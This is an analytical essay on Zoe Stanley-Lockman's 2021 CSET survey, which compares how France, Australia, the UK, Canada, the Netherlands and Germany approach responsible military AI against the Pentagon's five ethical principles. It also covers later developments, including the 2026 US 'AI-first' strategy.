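# Stanley-Lockman's 2021 survey of how US allies approach responsible military AI

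## What the report compares, and how

*Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, by Zoe Stanley-Lockman, surveys how six US allies approached the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) in their armed forces. It covers France, Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada, the Netherlands and Germany. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published it in August 2021. Stanley-Lockman, an analyst of military innovation and defence cooperation, compared the allies' public documents with the ethical principles of the US Department of Defense to find where they agreed and disagreed.

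The US Department of Defense, which the US government now calls the Department of War, adopted five principles for its own AI in February 2020. By 2021 it was trying to put them into practice and to lead other democracies in the same direction. Stanley-Lockman argued that it could not lead its allies without knowing what they already thought. The underlying worry is interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to operate together, which involves law, doctrine and procedure as well as equipment and data. Two armies that share a radio standard may still be unable to fight together if one army's lawyers won't let it act on the output of the other's intelligence software.

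Few people had looked at the allied documents together. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), a companion brief from the same month, covered partnerships in defence science and technology. The Canadian government wanted similar information about its own allies, and its defence department helped to pay for *Charting the Way Forward*, a study that Marijan (2021) published a month later with the research group Project Ploughshares.

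### The American benchmark

The five principles began in July 2018, when the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory body led by former Google head Eric Schmidt, to propose ethical principles for military AI. The work took 15 months. According to the board's *AI Principles* of October 2019, it held two public listening sessions at universities and three expert roundtables, consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. The roundtables included prize-winning computer scientists, retired generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. The board also tested the draft in a tabletop exercise and in a classified "red team" session, where participants look for weaknesses.

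Officials from close partner nations sat in the working group that assisted the board, so some allies knew the American thinking before they wrote their own papers. Where an allied text resembles the US principles, the two governments may not have reached the same view independently.

The Pentagon announced on 24 February 2020 that it had adopted the principles. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, they apply to combat and non-combat uses and build on existing law, including the law of war and the US Constitution. The adopted text is short, and most of the military examples come from the long supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, which explains the draft principles.

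The first principle, "responsible", requires Pentagon personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and care, and to remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. The board treated software as a tool with no legal or moral standing. A commander who orders troops to use an AI system in combat must understand its behaviour well enough to make an informed decision. The people who designed, bought and tested the system are also responsible for their part in the work before it reaches the field.

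"Equitable" means taking deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. If one of the armed services trains software on past promotion records to choose whom to promote, the software may repeat old prejudices reflected in those records. The board avoided the more usual word "fair" because the Pentagon wants an advantage in combat rather than a fair fight. The board also wanted some bias, since a targeting system should favour targeting enemy combatants and avoid targeting civilians.

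An AI capability is "traceable" when the relevant people understand how it was built and how it works, and when others can audit its methods, data and documentation. The board suggested data sheets that record where a dataset came from and what its makers assumed, and logs of who used a system and for what purpose. The logs would let a programme manager notice when a unit uses a system for something it wasn't designed to do.

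To be "reliable", a system needs explicit, well-defined uses, and testers must check its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. This can be hard for a decision aid that keeps taking in new data from the field, because it may produce estimates that testers can't check against a known right answer.

"Governable", finally, means that engineers must build the system so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and so that it can be disengaged or switched off if it behaves in unintended ways once deployed. For example, a system operating outside the conditions it was designed for might halt or return the decision to a human operator.

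The Pentagon changed the board's wording in several places before adopting it, and replaced "should" with "will" throughout.

| Principle | Board's draft, October 2019 | Adopted text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" are responsible for development, deployment, use and "outcomes" | "DoD personnel" are responsible for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | "Avoid" unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | "Minimize" unintended bias |
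| Traceable | "Technical experts" understand the technology | "Relevant personnel" understand it |
| Reliable | Test safety, security and "robustness" | Test safety, security and "effectiveness" |
| Governable | Avoid "unintended harm or disruption"; "human or automated" shutdown if behaviour is "escalatory" or otherwise unintended | Avoid "unintended consequences"; ability to shut down if behaviour is unintended |

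Stanley-Lockman noted three of these changes in an endnote (the loss of "harm", the wider group of people who must understand the technology, and the silence on whether a human or a machine does the switching off) and called the differences slight. That is fair for the subject of each principle, but the edits change how much the principles demand. Asking "relevant personnel" to understand a system is more demanding than asking only its engineers, while "minimize" is a weaker promise than "avoid", and the text no longer mentions responsibility for outcomes. The word "escalatory" had also referred to a specific fear, which the adopted wording still covers but no longer names. The Defense Innovation Board worried that AI systems might react to an enemy's systems faster than leaders could find a way to back down, and compared the remedy to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange.

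### From principles to a programme

Procurement officers need more than a list of principles to know what to write into a contract. On 26 May 2021, Kathleen Hicks, then U.S. Deputy Secretary of Defense, addressed this problem in a memorandum to the Pentagon's senior leaders, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021). She reaffirmed the five principles and called the work of carrying them out Responsible AI. The label is easy to misread because "responsible" is also the first of the five principles and other governments use the phrase more loosely.

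The memorandum sets out six "foundational tenets". They cover:

- governance and oversight;
- the trust of the troops who use the systems, through training and testing;
- tools and guidance for the whole life of an AI product, including its purchase;
- the inclusion of Responsible AI in the formal requirements for new systems;
- cooperation with industry, universities and allies;
- a trained workforce.

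Hicks gave the lead to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's coordinating office for AI. A working council of colonels, navy captains and civilians of similar rank would support it. The council had 120 days to report on acquisition, including any changes needed in handling supply chain risks, and 150 days to finish a full strategy.

That second deadline fell in late October 2021. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* is dated June 2022, about eight months later. Stanley-Lockman was therefore writing while the strategy was still in draft, and partly for the people drafting it. In the survey's recommendations, Stanley-Lockman assumes that the Pentagon wants to build on the five principles and bring allies along, which was reasonable in 2021, before the US changed course in 2026.

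### What counts as responsible military AI

Governments did not share a vocabulary. One ministry wrote of trustworthy AI, another of ethical AI, and a third of AI under the state's control. Stanley-Lockman chose not to compare the words for their own sake and used a working definition instead. Responsible military AI, in this sense, is the way defence organisations guide the development and adoption of AI so that they:

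1. respect the moral reasoning behind the responsible use of force;
2. comply with the law, and where possible improve compliance with it;
3. reduce risks and unintended consequences, for the sake of a safer international environment.

The third part goes well beyond the Pentagon's principles, which cover how the department builds and uses its own systems. It adds how states act towards one another, including on arms control and the spread of military technology, so the comparison can include countries whose interest in military AI is mainly diplomatic.

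Stanley-Lockman found two ideas common to all the frameworks. One is that existing law continues to bind the people who use AI. The other is human centricity, the idea that AI should serve human needs and that people stay responsible and accountable for decisions. In practice, this means designers should fit the machine to the way its users make decisions. Several governments never use the term, so Stanley-Lockman inferred the idea from what they wrote about the role of humans. Ideas this broad are easy for democracies to accept, so agreement on them is weaker evidence of a common policy than agreement on, say, a testing procedure would be.

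The survey leaves out autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Stanley-Lockman's first reason is that AI and autonomy are different things, a distinction the Defense Innovation Board had also drawn. Autonomous systems do not always use AI, and many AI systems raise ethical problems without being used in weapons. For example, promotion software can be biased, and an intelligence tool can mislead an analyst. The survey concentrates on these non-weapon uses, including mission support software, some command and control systems, cyberattack detection, intelligence tools and office systems.

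There were also practical reasons to leave out autonomous weapons. Diplomats had been discussing them at the United Nations since 2013, and a large literature already covered them. Less had been written about the rest of military AI, and defence ministries had more say over it. The Pentagon also had a separate policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 of 2012, so leaving weapons out made the comparison with the five principles more direct.

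Autonomous weapons were hard to separate from other military uses of AI. Stanley-Lockman acknowledged that many governments treat both under the heading of "military AI", and for some allies the best available evidence was a paper on autonomous weapons or on the enhancement of soldiers. Conclusions about how those allies regard ordinary decision support software are therefore inferred from evidence on related subjects.

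### Sorting allies by what they had published

Stanley-Lockman sorted the allies into three groups based on what each had made public. France and Australia had "articulated" views, with documents detailed enough to assess against the American principles. The United Kingdom and Canada had "emerging" views, with clear signs of ethical assessment processes but fewer comprehensive papers. The Netherlands and Germany had "nascent" views, with some evidence of interest but little published detail.

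A table compares allied ideas with the five American principles and adds rows for three themes that the Pentagon had not made into separate principles: state control over the technology, lawfulness, and ways for society to object or give feedback. The table does not include Germany. Stanley-Lockman warned that the lack of an equivalent does not prove disagreement, because the countries were at different stages of the work.

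The survey omits Japan and South Korea, two of the most important US allies in Asia, because their governments had not published views on responsible military AI. An endnote describes the domestic pressures in both countries. Researchers had called for a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, over its work with an arms manufacturer. Japan's Science Council had encouraged universities to screen out military research, and within a year 46 of 183 institutions had arranged to do so. Both governments still belonged to the AI Partnership for Defense, the American-led forum on military AI, so the lack of public views does not mean they had nothing to discuss. There is also little difference between countries the survey calls "nascent" and those it leaves out. It includes Germany, although the main German document came from the aircraft maker Airbus and a research institute, not from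 the government.

Stanley-Lockman acknowledged most of these weaknesses, calling the three groups a "subjective, flexible spectrum" and conceding that reliance on public information may partly explain the survey's "transatlantic tilt". Australia is the only one of the six countries outside Europe and North America. Many of the documents were non-binding technical reports or advisory opinions. The Australian paper came out of a single workshop and was not official policy, but it was enough to put Australia in the top group. Stanley-Lockman judged it too early to compare the bodies that would oversee this work.

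The larger problem is that the scale measures how much a ministry publishes, which depends on its secrecy as well as its progress. The Netherlands is in the lowest group, though Stanley-Lockman reports that observers often named it among the European allies with a more developed approach. Its defence ministry had sent an officer to the Pentagon's AI centre to work on responsible AI, and a Dutch roadmap for defence AI had been in preparation for some time. Germany is in the same group for a different reason. Its foreign ministry led on the international side of military AI, and public debate centred on autonomous weapons.

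Comparing public documents was also likely to favor the United States, because the Pentagon held public hearings and published its principles. Stanley-Lockman considered its process far more transparent than that of most allies. The United States did lead in formally adopting principles, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memo Outlines DOD Plans for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* describes its military as the first in the world to do so. But public documents from 2021 cannot show whether American forces were also ahead in applying such principles to actual systems. An American official planning joint work with an ally labeled "nascent" had reason to ask that ally's ministry what it was doing, rather than assume it had done little.

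## How six allies approached the ethics of military AI

By August 2021, none of the six allies had adopted formal ethical principles for military AI, unlike the Pentagon. Their documents ranged from a French ministerial strategy to a German industry paper on a planned combat aircraft, and differed in purpose as much as in content.

### France: AI that the state controls

The French Ministry of Armed Forces published *Artificial Intelligence in Support of Defence* in September 2019. Two years later, France was still the only European ally with a public strategy for military AI. The strategy's main idea is "controlled AI". The French word for "controlled", *maîtrisée*, describes AI that the state has mastered and can audit and govern without depending on foreigners. It does not mean that a human controls each action. Controlled AI must leave France free to act and able to work with its allies.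 It must also be trustworthy, resilient, responsible and upgradable over decades of service, and it must keep French information under French control.

The ministry worried that troops would not trust a critical system if they couldn't see how it reached its results. They might be right not to, because training data can be unrepresentative and an enemy can corrupt it on purpose. The ministry's remedy was to settle early how much trust each function needs:

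1. During design, the ministry analyses what the AI will do and how critical each function is.
2. That rating determines how safe, secure and explainable the function has to be.
3. The system must meet those thresholds before the ministry validates it.

Under this scheme, software that helps fly an aircraft would have to meet a stricter standard than software that sorts maintenance records. French forces also expect to fight with their communications cut or jammed, so a system must behave predictably in situations that are new to it.

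The approach then depends on validation, but Stanley-Lockman found little about it in the strategy. A system that passes its tests may behave differently in untested settings or change as it learns in service. The ministry said only that AI needs standards and certification schemes, and that the ministry should help create them. It did not explain how to check a system's trustworthiness after the design phase.

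France's defence ministry wanted records of which algorithms a system contains, how they fit together and what data trained them, to help investigators trace a malfunction. Weapons count as "critical applications" and have to be auditable. The ministry also wanted audits because it objected to a Chinese and American "stranglehold" on AI and refused to depend on technology that France does not control. Stanley-Lockman pointed out that restrictions on data rights or data transfers, including those of a foreign supplier, could therefore make a system count as uncontrolled. An American product could fail this test even if it worked well. The strategy is much vaguer about chips and cloud computing, which the ministry recognised were not French or European strengths.

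Readers of the French position have disagreed about whether it contains principles. In *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* (2020), Steven Hill, NATO's legal adviser until February 2020, identified three: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the responsibility of human command. He listed them beside the five American principles as if they were the same kind of thing. Stanley-Lockman objected that France addresses these themes but does not call them principles, and that they partly concern autonomous weapons rather than AI. The two may have been reading different texts. Hill cited an April 2019 announcement of the strategy on the website of France's delegation to NATO, while Stanley-Lockman worked from the full document of that September.

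The strategy also announced a Defence Ethics Committee, which began work in January 2020. The committee first examined soldier enhancement, then autonomy in lethal weapons. It did not address AI as a separate subject, and it explicitly excluded decision support software that has no lethal role. In both opinions, it warned against dependence on technology, because soldiers might become addicted to performance-enhancing drugs or devices and operators might accept a machine's answer too readily. The committee wanted troops to be able to complete a mission when the technology fails. Stanley-Lockman concluded that, in the French view, relying too much on AI would itself be irresponsible. This inference is reasonable, but it is based on opinions about other technologies.

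French officers were also debating whether a soldier's right to kill depends on sharing the danger. A 1999 French army text says the state gives the soldier the responsibility to inflict destruction and death "at the risk of his life". An operator directing a strike from far away runs no such risk, so some officers asked whether the operator's actions are still legitimate. One army colonel argued that soldiers must stay at the heart of the conflict, even if this somewhat reduces tactical effectiveness, because their presence preserves the moral legitimacy of the action. An obvious objection is that commanders have a duty to protect their own troops from avoidable danger. The ethics committee did not settle the matter, but it warned that distance can make operators feel detached and alter their judgment. Officers also wanted guidance for hostile activity below the threshold of armed conflict,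 where rules of engagement often don't apply.

France has kept its emphasis on sovereignty. In 2024 its defence ministry set up an agency to give the country its own command of defence AI.

### Australia: tools instead of principles

From 30 July to 1 August 2019, 104 people from 45 organisations met in Canberra to discuss the ethics of AI in defence. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020) wrote up the results for the defence department's science agency in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (the Method). The Australian Department of Defence (2021) released the report in February 2021 to support possible future policy.

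Participants posted ethical claims on an online platform, attached evidence for or against them, and voted. Only 56 of the 104 used it, but they produced 84 claims and cast 964 votes. The organisers kept the claims that more than 80 percent of voters agreed with, provided that enough people had contributed and the evidence was strong enough. They then consulted defence officials and sorted the results into 20 topics under five "facets", each with a question:

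- **Responsibility:** which people answer for what an AI system does?
- **Governance:** how do people keep control of the system?
- **Trust:** what gives troops, commanders and the public good reason to rely on it?
- **Law:** how can forces stay within the law when they use it?
- **Traceability:** what record is there of what the system did?

This filter dropped the contentious claims, so the facets reveal little about where Australian experts disagreed. Devitt and colleagues did not offer the facets as principles. Workshop participants had noted that existing lists of principles can contradict one another and have little effect without a method for applying them.

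Much of the discussion concerned AI that might make military decisions more humane. Devitt and colleagues gave the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for a fighter. Software that combined the conflicting evidence might have led the captain to reconsider. They added that a commander under attack may not have time to compare several scenarios. Workshop participants also shared some of France's concern that relying on foreign suppliers could leave a country with closed systems, which in Australia's case could be subject to American arms export rules.

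The Method comes with three tools, which bring ethical risk into the paperwork that engineers already produce for technical risk. Devitt and Copeland (2022), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, described how they work. A project team begins with a checklist of six tasks:

1. Describe the military setting in which the AI will operate.
2. Explain what kinds of decisions it will support.
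3. Explain how it works with human operators, and what will guard against misuse.
4. Name the ethical framework the team will follow.
5. Bring in experts on the relevant subjects.
6. Choose suitable methods of testing.

The team then fills in a risk matrix, a spreadsheet of ethical issues. For each issue, the team records the risk to the project if nobody deals with it, the planned action, the timeline, the current status and the name of the person accountable for the risk.

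Projects above a certain level of ethical risk also need a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP), in which the contractor shows the department how it will handle legal and ethical risks. Early in the project, the two sides negotiate which further plans the system needs, such as a software safety plan or a human factors plan. Compliance with the law is not negotiable, but the design affects what the law allows. For example, the lawyers would want to know whether a video feed is pixelated and whether the system can identify combatants. The answers help determine whether forces may use the system for targeting or only for intelligence.

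A LEAPP can also feed into an Article 36 review, the legal check on new weapons that an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. These reviews usually come late in a purchase, when the design is hard to change. Contractors also have a reason to address legal issues early, since a problem found late could delay the project or prevent the sale.

Stanley-Lockman called this link between risk assessment and contract requirements "one of the most concrete practices" that any US ally had developed. Devitt and Copeland quoted that praise in their chapter, but Devitt was the lead author of the Method, so the chapter is not independent support. They confirmed in November 2021 that Australia had still not adopted an ethics framework for defence AI. Without such a framework, a LEAPP would bind a contractor only if the contract required one.

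#### Athena AI

The most detailed example is Athena AI, a decision support system from a small Australian company of the same name. It looks for people and objects that troops must not attack, including civilians, the wounded, people surrendering, and sites with protected symbols, such as hospitals. When it finds one, it alerts the operator, who still makes the decision.

Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) described how the team built it in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, an article with the same title as the workshop report. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios in which soldiers had to make hard decisions based on limited intelligence. Philosophers, lawyers and specialists in human factors then worked out how software could support the laws of war in those situations. Their discussions produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months.

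The team also used the Data Ethics Canvas, a set of questions from the Open Data Institute, to ask what would happen if the data were biased or the system mislabelled something. The team recorded the answers in a risk matrix, which it checks at every project milestone. Design choices removed some risks, while others need continued monitoring. Operators still need training to interpret the system's confidence ratings and to know when to cross-check its output.

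Athena AI shows that a small company can carry out this kind of process, but it is weak evidence that the Method makes systems safer. The project started in 2018, before the workshop, and some of the Method's tools grew out of it. Roberson and colleagues did not mention a LEAPP, so the project provides no worked example of the Method's most demanding tool. They gave no figures for the classifier's accuracy, and further testing had yet to be done. Their group included Stephen Bornstein, from the company, and two people who helped write the Method. The government's own trial was more hypothetical, because the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Case Study* covers a command-and-control system that was only envisioned.

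#### Contestability

Australia's civilian AI principles include contestability, the idea that people can challenge the use or output of an AI system that significantly affects them. One reason for including it was "Robodebt", a government scheme that used a faulty algorithm to send welfare recipients inaccurate debt notices. In the armed forces, an officer might use such a right to challenge a software recommendation against their promotion.

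Stanley-Lockman wrote that the Method recommends importing contestability into the military, and treated this as a distinctive feature of the Australian approach. Devitt and colleagues made a weaker claim, reporting that workshop participants felt Defence should consider how people "could or should" contest the use of AI in military decisions, and should explain to the public any differences from civilian practice. Under that wording, Defence could still decide that some military decisions are not open to challenge. Nobody had defined a "significant" effect either, so an ally working with Australia in 2021 could not have known which joint projects might be open to challenge.

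### The United Kingdom and Canada: questions to ask

British guidance was more modest. In 2020 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research agency, published a "biscuit book", a short introduction to AI and autonomy. Two of its themes concern ethics. "Consent" covers whether the law, the organisation's policies and its partners would allow a project, and "confidence" covers whether people would have good reason to trust the result.

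Dstl asked readers whether they should pursue a capability at all, and whether they had considered the ethics of not pursuing it. It also asked who needs to trust the system, since a direct user and a regulator may need different evidence. It warned that anything involving legal matters "will take longer than you can possibly imagine", and that some types of algorithm will suit users better than others if they really need to know why a system produced an answer.

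Stanley-Lockman found no mechanism that obliged anyone to follow the guide, and the ministry's 2021 data strategy left ethics out of its data governance arrangements. The ministry has since published a policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022), with five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. In November 2024 it added a directive, Joint Service Publication 936, which turned much of what had been voluntary into binding rules.

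Canada's main document is the Military Ethics Assessment Framework, which researchers at the defence department's science agency designed in 2017. They wrote it for human enhancement, meaning technologies that improve soldiers' physical or mental abilities, but intended it to be broad enough for any emerging technology. It has 12 categories of question, including the laws of war, health and safety, equality, consent and effects on society. Some questions, such as who is liable when a technology fails, apply easily to AI, but others, such as whether an enhancement changes a soldier's morals, fit less well. An unusual category, "preparedness for adversaries", covers how enemies would view Canada's use of a technology and how they might use it themselves.

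The framework helps officials notice a problem but gives little advice on what to do next. Stanley-Lockman thought it would be more useful for deciding whether to start a project than for guiding design, procurement or legal review. The department's data strategy had a similar weakness. Its guiding principles called for managing data ethically throughout its life, but no line of work was dedicated to this.

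Canada did have binding rules from outside the military. The defence department is subject to the government's directive on automated decisions, which comes with an algorithmic impact assessment. Even so, the press reported in 2021 that the privacy commissioner had criticised the department for skirting federal rules when it used AI to try to improve workplace diversity. The department's 2024 AI strategy gives ethics a larger place than the earlier data strategy did, with "ethics, safety and trust" as one of five lines of effort.

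### The Netherlands and Germany: risks, arms control and a combat aircraft

The Dutch document, a 2020 report by TNO, lists the risks that experts and policymakers feared from AI in national security. TNO is a Dutch research organisation that works for the defence ministry. The list includes inaccurate decisions, interference with systems and loss of control, which are familiar concerns in military testing. It also includes deepfakes, financial fraud, the export of surveillance technology, and dependence on foreign technology companies. TNO did not propose ways for a defence ministry to reduce these risks. The Dutch government later hosted the first international summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in February 2023, and the defence ministry adopted a strategy for data science and AI covering 2023 to 2027.

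The German Foreign Office approached military AI through arms control, including how to stop dangerous technology from spreading. German politicians were comfortable with this subject because it let them promote security without discussing what the German armed forces should buy. The governing parties also opposed autonomous weapons in their 2018 coalition agreement, and the next coalition did the same in 2021. The defence ministry had published little about decision support or other uses of AI, and industry partly filled the gap.

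Airbus and the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up a forum on the ethics of the Future Combat Air System, a network of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that Germany, France and Spain were developing together. The forum's expert panel included theologians and officials from two German ministries, but nobody from France or Spain. In a 2021 white paper, the forum's engineers tested whether the European Union's assessment list for trustworthy AI, written for civilian systems, could help them design a weapon system.

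The engineers first divided the aircraft's AI into eight uses. Five raised serious ethical questions:

- mission planning and execution;
- detecting and identifying targets;
- situational awareness;
- flight guidance and control;
- threat assessment and aiming.

The engineers called the other three (cyber security and resilience, operator training, and reducing the aircraft's lifetime cost) "relatively uncritical from an ethical point of view". They found most of the EU questions applicable to the aircraft. They recommended that design teams try the questions case by case and that specialists be trained in ethical design.

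Stanley-Lockman objected to the "uncritical" label, especially for security and resilience, because both help make a system reliable. The white paper acknowledged the risks of bias and deception but did not connect them to the three uses it had set aside. It also did not necessarily match safeguards to how forces would use a system or to the type of AI inside it, as the French and Australian approaches were meant to do.

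The objection is persuasive, because a cyber security failure becomes a targeting failure if an enemy tampers with the software that identifies targets. Training matters for similar reasons, as the Athena AI team found with its confidence ratings. The engineers had some excuse, since this was an initial assessment and neither their government nor NATO had given them a military framework. But the company building the aircraft was deciding for itself which uses of the aircraft needed ethical scrutiny.

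## Where the allies and the United States agreed and differed

Stanley-Lockman concluded that American and allied views on ethical military AI mostly matched. Most of the differences came from civilian rules that some allies had applied to defence. The table below condenses the survey's comparison of terms from each country's documents with the five principles and three further themes. Entries wholly in brackets are looser matches.

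| Theme | United States | France | Australia | United Kingdom | Canada | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Responsible | Responsible | Responsibility | Policy and risk appetite | Accountability and liability | Managing exports that help adversaries |
| Equitable | Equitable | (Bias, within reliability) | (Part of trust) | Fair and equitable | Equality | – |
| Traceable | Traceable | (Explainability, documentation) | Traceability | Explainability | Privacy, confidentiality, security | – |
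| Reliable | Reliable | Trustworthy | Trust | Trust; assurance | Reliability and trust | Errors; loss of control |
| Governable | Governable (can be switched off) | (See "controlled") | Governance | Resilience (fails gracefully) | – | System interference |
| Controlled | – | Controlled (sovereignty) | (Sovereign capability) | – | – | Foreign dependence; lock-in |
| Lawful | Compliance with law | Compliance with law | Law | Legal | Compliance with law | – |
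| Feedback from society | – | – | (Contestability) | – | Effect on society; consent | Public opinion; undue influence |

A blank means that Stanley-Lockman found no equivalent in the documents, not that the government disagreed. The Dutch report listed risks, so there was no particular reason for it to include obedience to the law. Similarly, the American entry beside "controlled" is blank because the Pentagon's ethical principles don't mention dependence on foreign parts, although the Pentagon had studied it.

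The filled cells need as much care, because some of them match in heading more than in content. The table pairs "traceable" with a Canadian category about how forces store and share the information an enhancement collects, and whether an enemy could hack it. An army could handle all of that well and still have no record of how its software was built. The British entry beside "responsible" concerns whether an organisation and its partners would be willing to pursue a capability, rather than who answers for the results. Canadian "consent" covers whether soldiers may refuse an enhancement, and does not give the public a way to object.

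### Points of agreement

Stanley-Lockman identified four main points on which the allies and the United States agreed: existing law applies to military AI, people remain responsible for decisions, developers should identify ethical risks at the design stage, and technical checks should continue for as long as a system is in service. The governments also shared a motive, since a force that ignores these issues may add new dangers to its operations and expose itself to legal and political trouble.

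Some apparent differences were mostly in presentation. The Australian workshop report treated lawfulness as a separate facet and found no equivalent in other frameworks, but the American principles assume compliance with the law throughout. The Pentagon also has no principle called "trust", but the Australians matched their facet of that name to the American "reliable".

Nearly every document supports the first two of the four points. The other two would require a ministry to change more about how it buys and tests software, and support for them comes mainly from the United States, France and Australia.

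### Points of difference

The difference over sovereignty was the most likely to affect American companies. France had tied ethical AI to control over suppliers from the start. The Australian report listed sovereign capability and supply chains among its topics, and the Dutch worried about being locked in to foreign technology firms. The Pentagon took up the subject later, in a May 2021 memorandum that ordered a review of supply chain risks as part of Responsible AI. Stanley-Lockman warned that treating sovereignty as part of responsible AI could conflict with cooperation and with purchases that leave an ally dependent on the United States.

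Commercial rivalry was already straining some of these relationships. Marijan pointed to American pressure on the Dutch company ASML not to export chip technology to China. In September 2021, Australia decided to buy nuclear-powered submarines from the United States, and France, which lost a contract as a result, recalled its ambassadors from both countries. Both disputes show why an ally might want to limit its dependence on a friendly supplier, although neither was about AI ethics.

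Civilian rules posed a separate problem for data sharing. Australia was considering contestability, the ability to challenge an AI system's decisions, for its armed forces. Canada's defence department already had to follow the federal government's directive on automated decisions, including its algorithmic impact assessment. The European Union's data protection law exempts defence, but some member states chose to apply it to their armed forces. The United States had less civilian digital law when the Pentagon developed its principles. Partners planning to share personnel records or surveillance footage could therefore face privacy obligations that American officials didn't expect.

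Stanley-Lockman linked contestability to Australian "mateship", a military and national ethos that makes respectful disagreement with authority acceptable. The link is hard to test, and the Robodebt scandal is a more direct explanation for the civilian rule.

Governments could not simply copy civilian rules into military use, though. An appendix to the survey describes several conflicts between the EU's principles for trustworthy AI and the needs of armed forces. Under the principles, for example, AI should not deceive people, but armed forces depend on surprise. The principles also call for people to know when they are dealing with a machine, which could interfere with psychological operations.

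EU funding could extend ethical requirements beyond the reach of EU law. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development, can require an ethics screening before it releases money, and this could affect American participants too. In 2018 the European Parliament tried to bar EU funding for all military AI research, but the final agreement barred it only for lethal autonomous weapons.

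The allies also disagreed about how much "responsibility" covers. In the American principle, it means the judgment and care of Pentagon personnel. Germany's foreign ministry focused more on how states behave towards one another, including arms control and the spread of dangerous technology. The Dutch entry on exports reflects the same concern, and Britain sought international cooperation on AI ethics and regulation in its 2021 security review.

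This was a difference of emphasis, because the Defense Innovation Board had also wanted the United States to lead on international norms. Concern for state conduct did not always lead to calls for restraint, and some allied documents argued that a state has a moral duty to develop military AI so that it can protect itself from enemies who ignore the law.

The documents also differed in authority. The American principles were adopted policy, while many of the allied documents were only advisory. Canada's directive was binding but written for civilian use. Stanley-Lockman expected practice to depend more on the powers of the oversight bodies than on the wording of the principles.

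### How well the comparison holds up

The difference in authority also weakens the comparison, which sets a policy the Pentagon had adopted beside the results of an Australian workshop and a Canadian research paper on human enhancement. The Defense Innovation Board's draft would have been a closer match for the Australian report, since both were expert advice to a government. A reader could easily mistake the looser wording of the allied documents for weaker commitment.

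Because the survey's table uses the American principles as its main rows, it leaves out several allied concerns, even with three added themes. Canada's framework, for example, has categories for health and safety, a soldier's humanity and how adversaries might respond, none of which appears in the table. If the comparison had started with the Canadian categories, the American principles would have looked incomplete.

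The survey also classifies bias mitigation in Australia inconsistently, under "trust" in the main table but under "governance" in an appendix. The appendix partly explains this by connecting bias to both governance topics (human factors and confidence) and a trust topic (supply chains). The inconsistency is small and does not affect the broad findings, but it shows how much judgment went into fitting one country's ideas under another's headings.

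Marijan's survey is a useful check because it used a different sample. It covered the 13 founding members of the AI Partnership for Defense, along with Germany, Spain and the EU, so it included Israel, Japan and South Korea but not the Netherlands. Marijan read government policies and outside research, and gathered experts' views through a survey and webinars.

Marijan found no single blueprint for responsible military AI, but saw views converging at a general level on trustworthy, human-centred technology. Countries were converging on reliability, accountability and respect for rights as specific defence principles. Broader commitments to transparency, fairness, privacy and avoiding harm came largely from civilian AI policy. Most national AI strategies said little about defence, and Norway's left it out altogether.

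Marijan was less confident that this agreement would last. The United States preferred voluntary rules and gave priority to its industry, while the EU preferred regulation, and Marijan expected them to approach military AI differently as well. The EU was also divided, with France eager to field AI and Germany more cautious. Promises of transparency would also conflict with each ministry's wish to keep its capabilities secret. Marijan wanted talks to include China and Russia, since standards agreed only among allies would not stop adversaries from misreading each other's intentions.

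The two surveys relied on many of the same documents, so they are not fully independent, and Marijan's entries are short. They also conflict on some details. Marijan treated Germany as outside the partnership in September 2021, although Stanley-Lockman recorded that it had joined by May. Still, the two researchers used different samples, and both found broad agreement on principles and little detail on how to apply them.

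### The American change of course

The United States later moved away from the language it had promoted, a change neither survey predicted. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy ordering the armed forces to become an "AI-first" force. One section redefines Responsible AI under a heading that rejects "utopian idealism" in favour of "hard-nosed realism". It bars the Pentagon from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, or models whose suppliers impose usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Officials had 180 days, until early July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services.

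The strategy does not mention "equitable" AI. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, attacked the term in a speech at SpaceX on 12 January (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). He said "gone are the days of equitable AI" and linked it to diversity programmes and social justice, according to Lopez's official account, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He said responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful" systems that the department uses securely and within the law.

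This definition of "equitable" differed from the one the Pentagon had adopted in 2020, which concerned unintended bias in software. An image classifier that mistook one group of civilians for fighters more often than it did another group would have violated the 2020 principle. Testers might still catch the fault under the new definition if they treated it as an accuracy problem, but the definition does not require them to look for it.

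Stanley-Lockman described legal compliance as the minimum that allies expected, and the Australians hoped AI would help forces do better than that. Under the "any lawful use" contract rule, however, the law becomes the only limit that a supplier's terms may place on the Pentagon. The department can still restrict itself through its own policies, so the rule's effect depends on which of those policies survive.

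The strategy calls for removing "blockers" in data sharing, testing, certification, contracting and hiring, and it redefines Responsible AI without abolishing it. Defense One (2026) slightly overstated this when it reported that responsible AI and ethical considerations were among the blockers to be eliminated.

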